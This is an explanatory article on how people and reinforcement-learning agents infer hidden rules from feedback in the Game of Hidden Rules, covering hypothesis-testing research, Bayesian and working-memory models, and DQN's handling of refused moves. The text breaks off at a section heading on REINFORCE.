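# How people and reinforcement-learning agents learn hidden rules from feedback, and how to compare them fairly

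## Hidden-rule tasks and the learners being compared

In a hidden-rule task, an experimenter fixes a rule in advance without stating it, and the learner must work it out using only feedback on whether each attempt was right. Psychologists have used related tests for decades. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, for example, the test-taker sees an incomplete pattern of figures and chooses the figure that completes it. Machine-learning researchers now also give hidden-rule tasks to reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn from rewards and penalties for their actions.

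In a hidden-rule task, unlike in most machine learning, the experimenter knows exactly what there is to learn. *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence* (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a researcher who trains a program to label pictures knows the correct label for each picture but not which features of the picture make it correct. An experimenter who knows the hidden rule can check whether a person or a program has found it and count the attempts each needed. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Rutgers University developed the main environment for testing both people and programs this way, the Game of Hidden Rules (GOHR).

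### A short game, move by move

Suppose a board holds a red star and a red square side by side in the upper left, and a blue star and a black circle further down. There is a bucket at each corner, and the player must clear the board by putting each piece into a bucket that accepts it. Under the hidden rule, stars go in the top-left bucket, triangles in the top right, squares in the bottom right and circles in the bottom left.

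| Move | Piece | Bucket tried | Feedback | What the player can infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red star | Top right | Deny | This piece does not go there, at least not now |
| 2 | Red star | Top left | Accept | The reason could be its colour, its shape, its place on the board or its turn in a sequence |
| 3 | Red square | Top left | Deny | Colour and place drop out, since the square shares both with the star |
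| 4 | Blue star | Top left | Accept | Turn drops out: moves 3 and 4 came at the same point in any sequence, with opposite results |
| 5 | Red square | Top right | Deny | Squares go to one of the bottom buckets |
| 6 | Red square | Bottom right | Accept | Squares go here |
| 7 | Black circle | Bottom left | Accept | A guess that each shape has its own bucket pays off |

The player has cleared the board in seven moves with three errors. If the next board has a triangle, a player who believes that each shape has its own bucket will correctly put it in the top right, despite never having seen a triangle before. The feedback alone does not entail that choice, because a rule that sent triangles to the top left along with the stars would have produced the same seven responses. The player also relied on a prior, which is an expectation, held before the first move, about which rules are likely.

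### The board and the feedback

*The Game of Hidden Rules* (Pulick, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) describes the full game, which uses a 6 by 6 grid. The cells are numbered from 1 at the bottom left to 36 at the top right, and the buckets are numbered from 0 to 3, clockwise from the top left. Every piece has a shape, a colour and a position. By default there are four shapes (circle, triangle, square, star) and four colours (red, blue, black, yellow), but the experimenter can add more. The software either places the pieces at random or loads boards the experimenter laid out in advance. The published experiments typically start each board with eight or nine pieces.

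In each move, the player chooses one piece and one bucket. If the rule permits the move, the piece leaves the board. If not, the piece returns to its place and the player may try again. An episode is one board played to its end. *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, 2026) documents the current software, which returns "deny" when the bucket is wrong and "immovable" when the player cannot move that piece at that point. The software also ends an episode in stalemate when pieces remain and none of them can move. The player is never told why a move failed.

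### How an experimenter writes a rule

The notation is compact. Pulick, Menkov and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules*, build every rule from units that they call atoms, each with five fields in a fixed order: count, shapes, colours, positions, buckets. An asterisk in the shape, colour or position field means "any"; in the count field it means that the atom never runs out. The rule of the short game, which they call Shape Match, takes four atoms on one line:

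```
(*, star, *, *, 0) (*, triangle, *, *, 1) (*, square, *, *, 2) (*, circle, *, *, 3)
```

This rule is stationary: the buckets open to a given piece never change, whatever the player has done before. A non-stationary rule needs more than one line, or a count. Their rule Bottom then Top reads:

```
(1, *, *, *, [2,3])
(1, *, *, *, [0,1])
```

Only one line is active at a time. The first line applies at the start and allows any piece to go into either bottom bucket. Its count of 1 means that a single accepted move exhausts the atom. The line then has no permitted moves left, so the software activates the second line, which opens only the top buckets. The next accepted move exhausts that line too, and the first becomes active again with its count reset. The lines alternate this way until the board is clear. A player who has just put a star into the bottom left bucket and tries the same with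 another star is refused because the active line has changed, not because of any difference between the pieces.

Other non-stationary rules depend on which pieces are left on the board. For example, a rule can require all red pieces to go into bucket 1 before any blue piece can go into bucket 2. The software also stores the bucket that most recently accepted a piece, so a rule can require "the next bucket clockwise". The Clockwise rule differs between papers, with the 2022 version allowing the first piece to go into any bucket and the 2023 version requiring it to go into the top-left one.

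The active line changes only after an accepted move. A wrong guess therefore only adds an error, and the player can test several buckets in the same situation. This is why moves 3 and 4 of the short game were informative.

The GOHR's notation lets an experimenter change one element of a rule while keeping the board, the goal and the feedback the same. This is harder to do with existing games. Programs have mastered backgammon, chess and go, but the games differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which feature of chess makes it harder to learn than backgammon. In the GOHR, Shape Match and the 2023 version of Clockwise have different logical structures, but a player who guesses at random has a one-in-four chance of a correct move under either rule.

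There are also far too many possible rules to test one by one. If every piece must have at least one open bucket, each shape can have any of 15 combinations of buckets, which gives 15⁴, or 50,625, stationary rules based on shape alone. If the rule can depend on shape, colour and position together, there are 576 kinds of piece and therefore 15⁵⁷⁶ rules, a number with 678 digits. Any learner that succeeds within a few boards must favour some rules over others from the start.

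### Playing without error and knowing the rule

A policy is a learner's way of choosing a move in each situation. Pulick and colleagues call a policy sufficient for a rule if it produces error-free play from any board and any sequence of past moves. A player can have a sufficient policy without knowing the full rule. In their example, the rule allows red and blue pieces in buckets 0 and 1, and green and yellow pieces in buckets 2 and 3. A player who always puts red in 0, blue in 1, green in 2 and yellow in 3 will never make a mistake, but may not know that the other half of the permitted moves are allowed.

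Researchers nonetheless measure play. *Can We Distinguish Machine Learning from Human Learning?* (Bier, Kantor and colleagues, 2019) gave three reasons for doing so before the present game existed. Most reinforcement-learning agents store their policy in a table or a network of numbers, from which it is difficult to extract a readable rule. Even if researchers had a readable rule, they would need some measure of how close it came to the true one. And people may state one rule while playing by another. The 2023 experiment supported this last concern, as its players had to guess the rule after each episode and the experimenters found the guesses unreliable as a measure of understanding.

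### Reinforcement learning in five terms

In reinforcement learning, a program, called the agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. After each action, the environment returns a new situation and a numerical reward. Nobody shows the agent a correct move. These terms all apply to the game above.

The state is the information the agent may use to choose its move. In the GOHR, the current board is not enough, because a non-stationary rule depends on what came before and all the evidence about any rule lies in past moves. The 2023 study therefore defines the state as the whole sequence of boards and moves so far. That sequence is too large to handle in practice, so agents receive a shortened encoding of it.

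An action is a move from one of 36 cells to one of 4 buckets, so there are 144 actions. At any moment, most of them are pointless because their cell is empty.

After each move, the learner receives a reward of 0 if the move was accepted or −1 if it was refused. The total reward for an episode is therefore minus the number of errors, which is −3 for the short game.

The policy, written π, now has the precise sense of a function from states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on if it keeps to that policy:

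$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t} R_k \;\middle|\; S_t = s\right]$$

Here R_k is the reward at move k, T is the end of the episode, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later errors count for less. The errors in the short game fell on moves 1, 3 and 5, so with γ = 0.9 the discounted total is −(1 + 0.81 + 0.6561), or about −2.47. A sufficient policy has a value of 0, the highest possible. A policy that guesses at random with a one-in-four chance of success makes three errors on average for every piece it clears, so its undiscounted value at the start of a nine-piece board is −27. As the agent learns, the value of its policy rises from somewhere near −27 towards 0. The algorithms differ in how they change the policy.

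This scheme rewards a policy with few errors but does not require the agent to represent the rule. A refusal gives the agent little information about how to reduce its errors. When a piece has one permitted bucket, a single −1 rules out only one of the three wrong buckets.

### Four kinds of learner

The first learners in the comparison are people, who bring existing concepts to the task. The 2023 study recruited roughly 25 people for each rule through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and each played three to seven episodes of a rule. They were new to the GOHR but already knew what stars and colours are and which way a clock turns. Bier and colleagues showed how much such concepts matter by giving their own participants a puzzle that asked what distinguishes one set of drawings from another. Although the "circle" drawings had no visual features in common, more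 than 95% found the answer, triangles versus circles, because they already had the category and needed only to try it.

Agents trained from random weights are at the opposite extreme. Weights are the adjustable numbers from which a neural network computes its output. These agents learn a rule by changing their weights after feedback, so they are called weight-updating agents. In the 2023 study, each algorithm had 50 separate runs per rule. Each run started from new random weights, involved only one rule, and lasted 4,000 episodes for one algorithm and 60,000 for the other. The agents that Mathew and colleagues describe in 2026 also learn by changing weights. Their input consists of the current board and the six most recent successful boards with the moves made on them. Because the input leaves out refused moves, those moves can influence later play only through their effect on the weights,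 whereas a person may remember them.

Meta-trained agents first train on many different tasks, until their weights encode a general procedure for learning tasks of that family. The experimenter then freezes the weights and presents a new rule. The agent can learn this rule only in context, from the record of moves and responses in its input. It may need few attempts, but only because it has already made many on other rules, and its prior depends on the training tasks its designers chose.

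Language-model agents also keep their weights fixed while they play. Their developers trained them on vast amounts of text and then, in part, by reinforcement learning on tasks that may be unrelated to the test. During play, the agent receives a description of the board and writes its next move. Software called the harness controls what the agent sees and remembers. *Objective Metrics for AI Assurance* (Gallos, 2026) reports that earlier language models could not solve the GOHR and that recent ones do much better. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train agents specifically in learning hidden rules. *Witness* (2026) describes training on a suite of hidden-rule games, followed by tests on rules left out of the training.

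"The RL agent" can therefore mean a network that learned this one rule by reinforcement, a network that learned by reinforcement how to learn rules, or a language model for which reinforcement was one late stage of training. This ambiguity makes counts of attempts hard to compare. For an agent trained from random weights, the count covers all of its experience. For a language model, the count starts after training and so leaves out nearly all of its experience, as it does for a person. An experimenter can also reset an agent to random weights and run it again, but clearing a language model's record of the game does not remove what it learned about puzzles, shapes and sequences during training.

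The reasons for failure also do not carry over from one kind of learner to another. The 2023 study attributes its agents' trouble with Shape Match to their encoding, which represents a star in one cell as unrelated to a star in another. A language model that reads the word "star" for both cells does not face that obstacle, but it may face others. Even two language models can fail for different reasons. *Witness* compared a prompt that stated the rules of each game with a prompt of equal length that gave only general advice. For Opus-5, a model from Anthropic, stating the rules raised the score by 34.1 points to 97.8, on a measure that compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline. The model solved every level tested when given the rules, so its main difficulty had been finding them. A second model still struggled when given the rules, so its low score was only partly due to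 difficulty in learning them.

### Why anyone proposed the comparison

A program may need millions of examples where a child needs a handful, but Bier and colleagues observed that such raw totals do not show which tasks suit which learner. They proposed looking for reversals in order, which are pairs of rules where the first is harder than the second for machines but easier than the second for people. A reversal does not depend on the units used to measure difficulty. They chose reinforcement-learning agents as the machines because these, like people, try moves, receive rewards or penalties and adjust.

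Their example was a simpler game, with 20 positions along a line, five to ten coloured blocks and a bucket at either end. One player invents a rule, such as removing the blocks from left to right and putting each in the nearest bucket, and a second player tries to discover it. They also suggested excluding rules that depend on failed attempts, which the GOHR still excludes. The 6 by 6 board and the rule notation were in place by 2022. The comparison of people with two algorithms followed in 2023, and a journal version, *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning with the Game of Hidden Rules* (2024), appeared in IEEE Access.

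These comparisons should help people decide whether to give problems without a known procedure to people or to machines. The 2019 proposal uses the term "triage" for assigning each problem to whichever learner is more likely to infer the right rule in time for the solution to be useful. The Rutgers project that Gallos presents extends the question to teams, with experiments in which people and AI systems cooperate or compete. Bier and colleagues said they did not yet know how well results from a board game would transfer to diagnosing a faulty generator or identifying a fraudster's methods, two of the applications they had in mind.

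## How people search for a rule

People usually learn a hidden rule by testing guesses rather than just accumulating feedback. They guess a rule, choose a move that tests it, and revise the guess when the feedback contradicts it. Psychologists call these guesses hypotheses, and since the 1950s they have studied how people decide what to test next.

Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin published a founding set of experiments in 1956. *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) describes one that used 81 cards, which varied in four attributes with three values each: the shape of the figures, their colour, their number and the number of borders. Participants picked cards one at a time to learn whether each fit a concept the experimenters had chosen, such as "red circles".

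Bruner and his colleagues distinguished four strategies. In successive scanning, a participant holds one hypothesis, picks cards that fit it and drops it when one turns out not to belong. In simultaneous scanning, the participant keeps every surviving hypothesis in mind and eliminates several with each card, which takes fewer cards but strains memory. In conservative focusing, the participant starts from a card that belongs and changes one attribute at a time. In focus gambling, the participant changes several attributes at once, which saves time if the new card also belongs, but if it does not, any of the changes could be responsible.

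Suppose the first card that belongs shows two red circles and one border. Each of the four attributes either matters or does not, and at least one must matter, so 15 concepts fit. Conservative focusing finds the right one in four tests, one per attribute. Successive scanning can stop at the wrong one. For example, if the concept is "red figures" and the participant is testing "red circles", all nine red-circle cards will fit the wrong guess, because they are among the 27 red cards. In the short game of the previous section, the player came close to conservative focusing on move 3 by trying a red square from the next cell in the bucket that had just accepted a red star.

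### The 2-4-6 task

Peter Wason suspected that the cards on display helped people, since seeing a red square might remind someone to test it. In his own task, no options were on display and the number of possible tests was unlimited. He told 29 psychology students, one at a time, that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule about the relation between three numbers. They wrote down more sets of three, with a reason for each, and he told them whether each set fit the rule. He asked them to announce the rule only when they were highly confident, and they could continue after a wrong announcement for up to 45 minutes. They could see all their earlier sets on a record sheet.

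The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Most people first think of something narrower, such as "increasing by two". Anyone who tests that idea with 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24 will hear "yes" each time, because numbers that increase by two are also in increasing order.

Six of the 29 students gave the correct rule at their first announcement. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one announced nothing. The successful six tried an average of eight sets before announcing a rule, compared with 3.7 for the 22 who were wrong. For each student, Wason divided the number of sets that conflicted with the student's own stated reasons by the number that agreed. This ratio averaged 1.79 for the successful six and 0.24 for the others. Eighteen of the 22 wrong first announcements included the reason the student had given for the first set.

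Of the thirteen students who announced only one wrong rule, ten got the rule right at their next announcement. But after more than half of all rejections, the next set a student wrote down still fitted the rule Wason had just rejected. Three students announced the same rule again in different words, apparently believing it was new.

Wason concluded that few intelligent adults spontaneously try to refute their own beliefs. As a milder explanation for the first mistake, he considered that students used to number-series puzzles might have expected only one rule to fit 2, 4, 6. That would not explain the nine who made repeated mistakes.

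### When it makes sense to test what one expects

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, agreed that Wason's students mostly tested cases that should fit their hypotheses, but disputed how this had been interpreted. They called this a positive test, and a test of a case that should not fit the hypothesis a negative test. A positive test can also refute a hypothesis, if the answer is "no". The only reason positive tests could not refute the obvious guesses in the 2-4-6 task was that Wason had chosen a broader rule. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", a student who believed it was "increasing by two" could have found the mistake only by a positive test, such as 1, 3, 5.

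The learner cannot know in advance which situation applies, so Klayman and Ha asked which kind of test is more likely to expose an error. Let p be the share of all cases that fit the true rule, and assume that the hypothesis covers about the same share. Then:

$$P(\text{refutation} \mid \text{positive test}) = \frac{1-p}{p}\; P(\text{refutation} \mid \text{negative test})$$

Positive tests are more likely to be useful than negative tests if fewer than half of all cases fit the rule. Klayman and Ha argue that this condition usually holds outside the laboratory, where people want to explain uncommon things such as a disease.

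The formula applies directly to the Game of Hidden Rules. Shape Match, the rule of the short game, allows 4 of the 16 combinations of shape and bucket, so p is 1/4 and a positive test is three times as likely as a negative test to reveal a mistake. For example, a player who has mixed up the buckets for squares and triangles expects four combinations to work, but two of them will fail, so a positive test has a 1/2 chance of revealing the mistake. The player expects the other twelve to fail, but two of them will work, so a negative test has a 1/6 chance. Positive tests are also refused less often, and each refused move counts as an error.

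The problem recurs when the rule permits more than the player believes. Suppose a player always puts red pieces in bucket 0 without error, although bucket 1 would accept them too. Like Wason's students, this player could discover the rest of the rule only by trying a move they expect to fail, and the scoring gives them no reason to try one. Klayman and Ha cite several experiments in which people cared more about avoiding failures, and less about finding every case that works, when each success earned a reward.

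Rewording the task can remove the difficulty. In 1980, Ryan Tweney and colleagues repeated Wason's task but called the sets that fitted the rule DAX and all the others MED. Participants made even fewer negative tests than usual but did much better, because they treated DAX and MED as two rules and made positive tests of both.

### The Bayesian account

Bayesian models describe what an ideal learner would believe after each response. The learner starts with a prior probability P(h) for every hypothesis h, and updates it on the data d:

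$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

P(d | h) is the probability of seeing the data d if hypothesis h is true. When the learner chooses the tests and the feedback is reliable, this probability is either 1 or 0, so a response eliminates the hypotheses that predicted a different one and leaves the relative odds of the rest unchanged. Testing 8, 10, 12 therefore could not help Wason's students decide between "increasing by two" and "increasing", because both rules predicted "yes".

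Wason chose the opening example, 2, 4, 6, to mislead. Suppose a student mistakenly assumes that he picked it at random from all the sets of three whole numbers from 1 to 100 that fit his rule. There are 96 such sets that increase by two and 161,700 that increase by any amount, so 2, 4, 6 is about 1,700 times as probable under the narrower rule. Given that assumption, the student is right to prefer the narrower rule at first.

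The formula also explains the last step of the short game, in which a player who had never seen a triangle was confident about where it would go. Suppose that the player knows that shape decides the bucket, and gives equal prior weight to two ideas. Under the first, each shape has a bucket to itself, which allows 24 assignments. Under the second, each shape's bucket was drawn independently, which allows 256. The seven moves leave 1 assignment of the 24 and 4 of the 256. Before the game, the probability that triangles go in the top right was 1/4. Afterwards it is

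$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{24} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{256}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{24} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{4}{256}} = \frac{35}{44} \approx 0.80$$

The player has become fairly sure about triangles from evidence about stars, squares and circles alone.

Priors also determine how many errors a learner should expect. Suppose a learner knows that each of four shapes belongs in one of four buckets and that no two shapes share a bucket. For the first shape, the right bucket is equally likely to be the first, second, third or fourth one tried, so the learner makes 0, 1, 2 or 3 errors, or 1.5 on average. Three buckets remain for the second shape, with an average of 1 error, and two for the third, with an average of 0.5. Only one bucket remains for the last shape, so it adds no errors. The expected total is 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 3 errors, and the worst case is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. A learner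 who does not assume that the buckets differ makes an average of 1.5 errors per shape and at most 3, for an expected total of 6 and a worst case of 12.

Both counts hold only if the learner remembers every failed move. A learner who remembers which bucket worked for a shape, but forgets which ones didn't, will sometimes repeat a failed move, which doubles the expected number of errors.

| What the learner assumes | Expected errors, remembering refusals | Worst case, remembering refusals | Expected errors, forgetting refusals |
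|---|---|---|---|
| Each shape has a bucket to itself | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Shapes may share a bucket | 6 | 12 | 12 |

These totals are for learning the whole rule, provided all four shapes appear. By comparison, random guessing makes 27 errors on a single nine-piece board.

A learner may also expect an old rule to return. In *Cognitive Control Over Learning*, Collins and Frank built a model inspired by Bayesian statistics in which the learner infers which hidden set of rules applies. In a new context, the learner decides whether to reuse a known set or create another.

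People tend to expect a rule even where there is none. Jin, Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning of predictable rules mixed with random reinforcement in humans*, asked participants to choose between pairs of pictures. Some pictures had a hidden ranking, and the higher-ranked picture was always correct. Feedback on the other pictures was random. About 40% of participants never learned the real ranking. Most of those who learned it also behaved as though the other pictures had a ranking, and the stronger this imaginary ranking was, the more confident they were in it. Many gave it up only when the experimenters changed the feedback so that favouring particular pictures lost them points.

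### Holding one hypothesis and changing it

No player can track every rule that can be written in the game's notation. Sampling accounts propose that people approximate the Bayesian ideal by holding one or a few hypotheses and switching to another when the evidence contradicts what they hold. The number of errors they make then depends on how they choose the next hypothesis. Suppose a learner holds one of the 24 one-to-one assignments of shapes to buckets, keeps it until a move fails, and then draws a new one at random. On average, this learner makes 23 errors before reaching the correct assignment, while a learner who keeps the pairings that have worked and reassigns only the refused shape makes between 3 and 6, depending on how many refusals it remembers.

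One of Wason's students, a 19-year-old woman, kept making small changes to her proposed rule. She first announced that each number was two more than the last. Her next three announcements were nearly the same rule: the middle number was the average of the other two, the two gaps were equal, and the same number was added each time. After 17 minutes, she announced the correct rule, any three numbers in order of magnitude, on her fifth attempt.

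If people search this way, a person's performance should stay flat while their hypothesis is wrong and jump once it is right. Averaging over many people can hide these jumps because they come at different times. The same account predicts that some simple rules will be hard to find. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2024), in *Why some simple probabilistic rules are difficult to learn*, tested this with a coin game. Participants saw two players each choose heads or tails, then predicted what one of them, "the alien", would choose next. The alien followed its rule 80% of the time. Under one rule it repeated its own choice, and under another it switched. Under the third, known as XOR, it chose heads if the two players had matched and tails if they had not, or the reverse.

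In the longest version, 86 people each faced one rule for 320 trials. Those with a repeating or switching rule learned to predict it, but those with the XOR rule stayed near chance. The learning curves levelled off early. Lack of evidence cannot explain the failure, because there are only four combinations of heads and tails to learn about. If each came up ten times in the first forty trials, and the alien followed its rule eight times out of ten, the evidence about each combination would favour the right prediction by 4⁶, or 4,096, to 1.

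Chen and colleagues explain the result with a model in which the learner spreads belief over several hypotheses, and belief can move between two hypotheses only if a single operation turns one into the other. When they fitted the model to people who had faced one rule, it also predicted how well others did on the remaining two. A reinforcement-learning model that adjusted a weight for each rule could match the data only if its starting biases differed from rule to rule, which amounts to describing the result without explaining it. The XOR finding is well supported, but it comes from a task with unreliable feedback. Chen and colleagues note that people can learn such combinations when the feedback is always true, as it is in the Game of Hidden Rules.

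### Taking familiar cues away

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people depend on prior knowledge by removing it piece by piece. They built a game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, collects a key and reaches a door. Players were not told the goal. The researchers then redrew the game in several ways while keeping its layout, its reward and the shortest route to the door unchanged. A separate group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version.

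| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Distinct game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Textures fill the empty space, hiding what can be climbed or stood on | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects have misleading looks, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
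| As with the textures, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| As with the plain blocks, but decoy blocks hide the real objects | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of these visual cues hidden together | about 20 | about 40 | about 27,000 |

Turning the game on its side or reversing the arrow keys raised the time to about 3 minutes. Performance fell most when the game hid two very general regularities, that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. The versions that hid these regularities were built on versions that already lacked other cues, so the fair comparison is with those earlier versions. Against them, the time rose from 4.3 to 7.7 minutes for objects and from 4.7 to 7.6 minutes for similarity. In the last version, many players gave up before the end and the team had to raise the pay, so 20 minutes may understate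 the difficulty.

When textures hid the ladders and platforms, players started slowly, then climbed quickly once they had worked out which texture marked which object. When every ladder and platform looked different, learning to recognize one did not help with the next, and players were still exploring slowly near the top.

The redrawn games might just have been harder to see. To check, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent on redrawn versions of a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for it. The agent took about as long without the cues to meaning, objects or climbing as with them. It needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network treats similar patches of an image similarly. In an earlier pair of small games, redrawing raised the number of actions people needed from about 3,000 to 6,500,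 while the agent needed about 4 million in each.

Strong expectations can also stop people from looking further. In one last game, a robot stood near a princess, and rewards were hidden elsewhere on the screen. All 30 human players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Working memory, habit and incremental learning

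The accounts so far treat people as reasoners. A separate tradition in psychology and neuroscience models human learning from reward with the same kind of algorithm that trains artificial agents, in which each outcome raises or lowers the stored value of an action. If people learn that way, they and the agents differ mainly in their priors and their speed. Collins and Frank (2012) argued in *How much of reinforcement learning is working memory, not reinforcement learning* that much of what looks like this kind of learning is working memory.

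In a task developed by Collins and Frank, a participant sees one picture at a time and presses one of three keys. Each picture has one correct key, and the feedback is always true. A participant who remembered everything would average one error per picture, by the same calculation as for shapes and buckets. The experimenter varies the number of pictures to learn at once from two to six. This number should not affect incremental learning, which stores separate values for each picture. But it should matter for working memory, the short-term store for information in active use, which can hold only a few items. People learn almost perfectly with two pictures and gradually with six. Collins and Frank concluded that a fast, limited memory works alongside slow reinforcement learning. One gene variant affected their model's estimates of memory capacity, and a different one affected the slow learning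 rate.

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model*, later questioned the slow part as well, reanalysing seven data sets from 594 people. Each picture had two wrong keys. If errors lower the value of a key, people who press a wrong key should tend to choose the one that has led to fewer errors. They did so when there were few pictures. With six pictures, the tendency disappeared in four of the five data sets that included that many, and no model that combined memory with reinforcement learning reproduced this.

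The model that fitted best replaces the slow reinforcement learner with a habit. A standard learner changes a stored value Q by

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

where α is the learning rate and r is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an error. The habit process sets r to 1 in both cases, so pressing a key strengthens it whatever the outcome. With Q at 0.33 and α at 0.1, an error lowers the standard learner's value to 0.30 and raises the habit's to 0.40. On its own such a habit performs at chance. Combined with a memory that steers choices towards the right key, it mostly repeats correct responses, and in Collins's simulations the result looked much like reinforcement learning.

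In *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning*, Bera, Fengler and colleagues (2026) defend the view that people use slow reinforcement learning as well as working memory. The two often favour the same key, so choices alone do not separate them well. Response times help because slow learning should make people gradually faster. When the model was fitted to choices and response times from 87 healthy participants, the estimated learning rate for the slow process was 0.0073. At that rate, ten correct responses raise a value from 0.33 to only about 0.38, although the model's steep choice rule turns small differences into clear preferences. With the rate set to zero, the model no longer matched people's accuracy or response times.

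That last test does not rule out Collins's proposal, because it removes the slow process altogether, whereas she replaces it with one that ignores outcomes. The results of a second test are harder to explain by habit alone. After the learning phase, participants saw pairs of pictures from different blocks and chose the one that had earned more reward. Every picture had appeared ten times, so they needed some lasting record of the outcomes. The values from the learning phase predicted these choices well, although the model had not been fitted to them. Collins accepts that delayed tests of this kind agree with standard reinforcement learning, and that her data do not rule out a model with all three processes. The evidence therefore favours a weak but lasting record of reward, though how much it affects choices during learning is still disputed.

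Both sides accept that memory accounts for most of the fast learning. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) gives similar evidence from a task in which people repeatedly chose among four options for points. The latest reward replaced the stored value of the chosen option, and only the values of the other options changed gradually. Brain data may not settle the remaining disagreement, since Yoo and Collins report in *How Working Memory and Reinforcement Learning Are Intertwined* that the networks supporting the two processes overlap considerably.

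In practice, a player facing a hidden rule is limited by how much this memory holds. Bera and colleagues estimated its capacity at about 2.7 pictures for healthy participants. If a similar limit applies to shapes and buckets, a player who stores each refusal as a separate fact will soon forget some of them and make more of the errors in the right-hand column of the error table. A hypothesis such as "each shape has its own bucket" leaves fewer facts to store.

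## How reinforcement-learning agents acquire a rule

A person who tries a red square in the bucket that just accepted a red star is probably testing an idea, and a refusal gives them reason to drop it. An agent that starts from random weights has no such idea. When its move is refused, it receives a reward of −1, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the same move slightly less likely on similar boards. Anything it learns about the rule comes from many such adjustments. In-context agents instead keep their weights fixed and use the record of the game to choose moves.

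Move 3 of the short game, in which the top-left bucket refused the red square, makes a good test case for both.

### One refused move in DQN

DQN (deep Q-network) is the algorithm DeepMind used in 2015 to train agents on Atari video games. Its network takes an encoded state and estimates the discounted reward that will follow each action. In the GOHR it computes 144 estimates, one for each action. Pulick and colleagues mask every action that refers to an empty cell, so with three pieces left at move 3, 12 actions remain. Apart from occasional random moves, the agent chooses the unmasked action with the highest estimate.

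Say the red square is in cell 32, and the network gives the action "cell 32 to bucket 0" a value of −0.75, the average reward for a random guess. The bucket refuses the piece, and the algorithm computes a target for that value:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(\phi(s'), a^*; \theta^-), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} Q(\phi(s'), a'; \theta)$$

Here r is the reward of −1, φ(s′) is the encoded state after the move, and θ stands for the network's weights. The current network picks the best next action, a*, and an older copy of the network, with weights θ⁻, supplies its value. The algorithm refreshes the copy only every 100 steps, which keeps the target from shifting with each adjustment. It then moves the weights so that the value comes closer to the target:

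$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(y - Q(\phi(s), a; \theta)\big)\,\nabla_\theta Q(\phi(s), a; \theta)$$

The gradient ∇Q is the direction of weight change that raises the value fastest, and the learning rate α is 0.0001. Since y is below −0.75, the update moves the weights in the opposite direction, which lowers the value.

Pulick and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.001, so the term for future reward nearly vanishes and y is about −1.001. The agent therefore learns to estimate how likely each move is to be refused, and each value is roughly that probability with a minus sign. Such a small γ suits the GOHR because every error shows up at once and a player who always finds an accepted move gets the highest possible total. It would work badly in chess, where the benefit of a sacrifice may appear only twenty moves later.

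The update has the same form as the one used by the standard learner in Collins's analysis of human habits, but that learner stores each value separately. A network computes all 144 values from shared weights, so lowering one value also changes others, which may or may not help.

The encoded state leaves out refused moves, so the DQN network receives the same input after a refusal as before it. One small adjustment to the network rarely changes which action has the highest value, so the agent would keep repeating the refused move. Pulick and colleagues therefore add each refused move to the mask and keep it there until a move is accepted.

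That mask works as a short but perfect memory, and it reduces errors even before the agent has learned anything. When k pieces are left and each has one permitted bucket, k of the 4k possible moves are correct. A random player who never repeats a refused move makes 3k/(k + 1) errors on average before finding a correct one. The total from nine pieces down to one is about 21 errors per board, compared with 27 for pure guessing.

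### Exploration and replay

An agent that always took the highest-valued action might never try the moves that would correct its values. DQN therefore makes a random move with probability ε, which shrinks with the number of moves m:

$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{end}} + (\varepsilon_{\text{start}} - \varepsilon_{\text{end}})\,e^{-m/200}$$

In the 2023 experiments, ε, the probability that the agent moves at random, starts at 0.99 and ends at 0.0001. It is 36% after 200 moves and less than 1% after 1,000. The agent therefore makes nearly all of its deliberately random moves early in a run of 4,000 boards.

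Unlike a person's tests, these random moves are not chosen for what they might reveal. DQN might make the informative pair of moves 3 and 4 from the short game, but only by chance or because those moves had the highest estimated values.

The agent compensates by using each result many times. It stores its latest 30,000 moves in a replay buffer, each with its reward and the states before and after it. After each new move, the agent draws 256 stored moves at random and uses them to adjust its weights. Once the buffer is full, a move is drawn about 256 times on average before newer moves push it out. The refusal at move 3 therefore counts as one error in the agent's score but contributes to hundreds of weight adjustments.

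### The same move in REINFORCE

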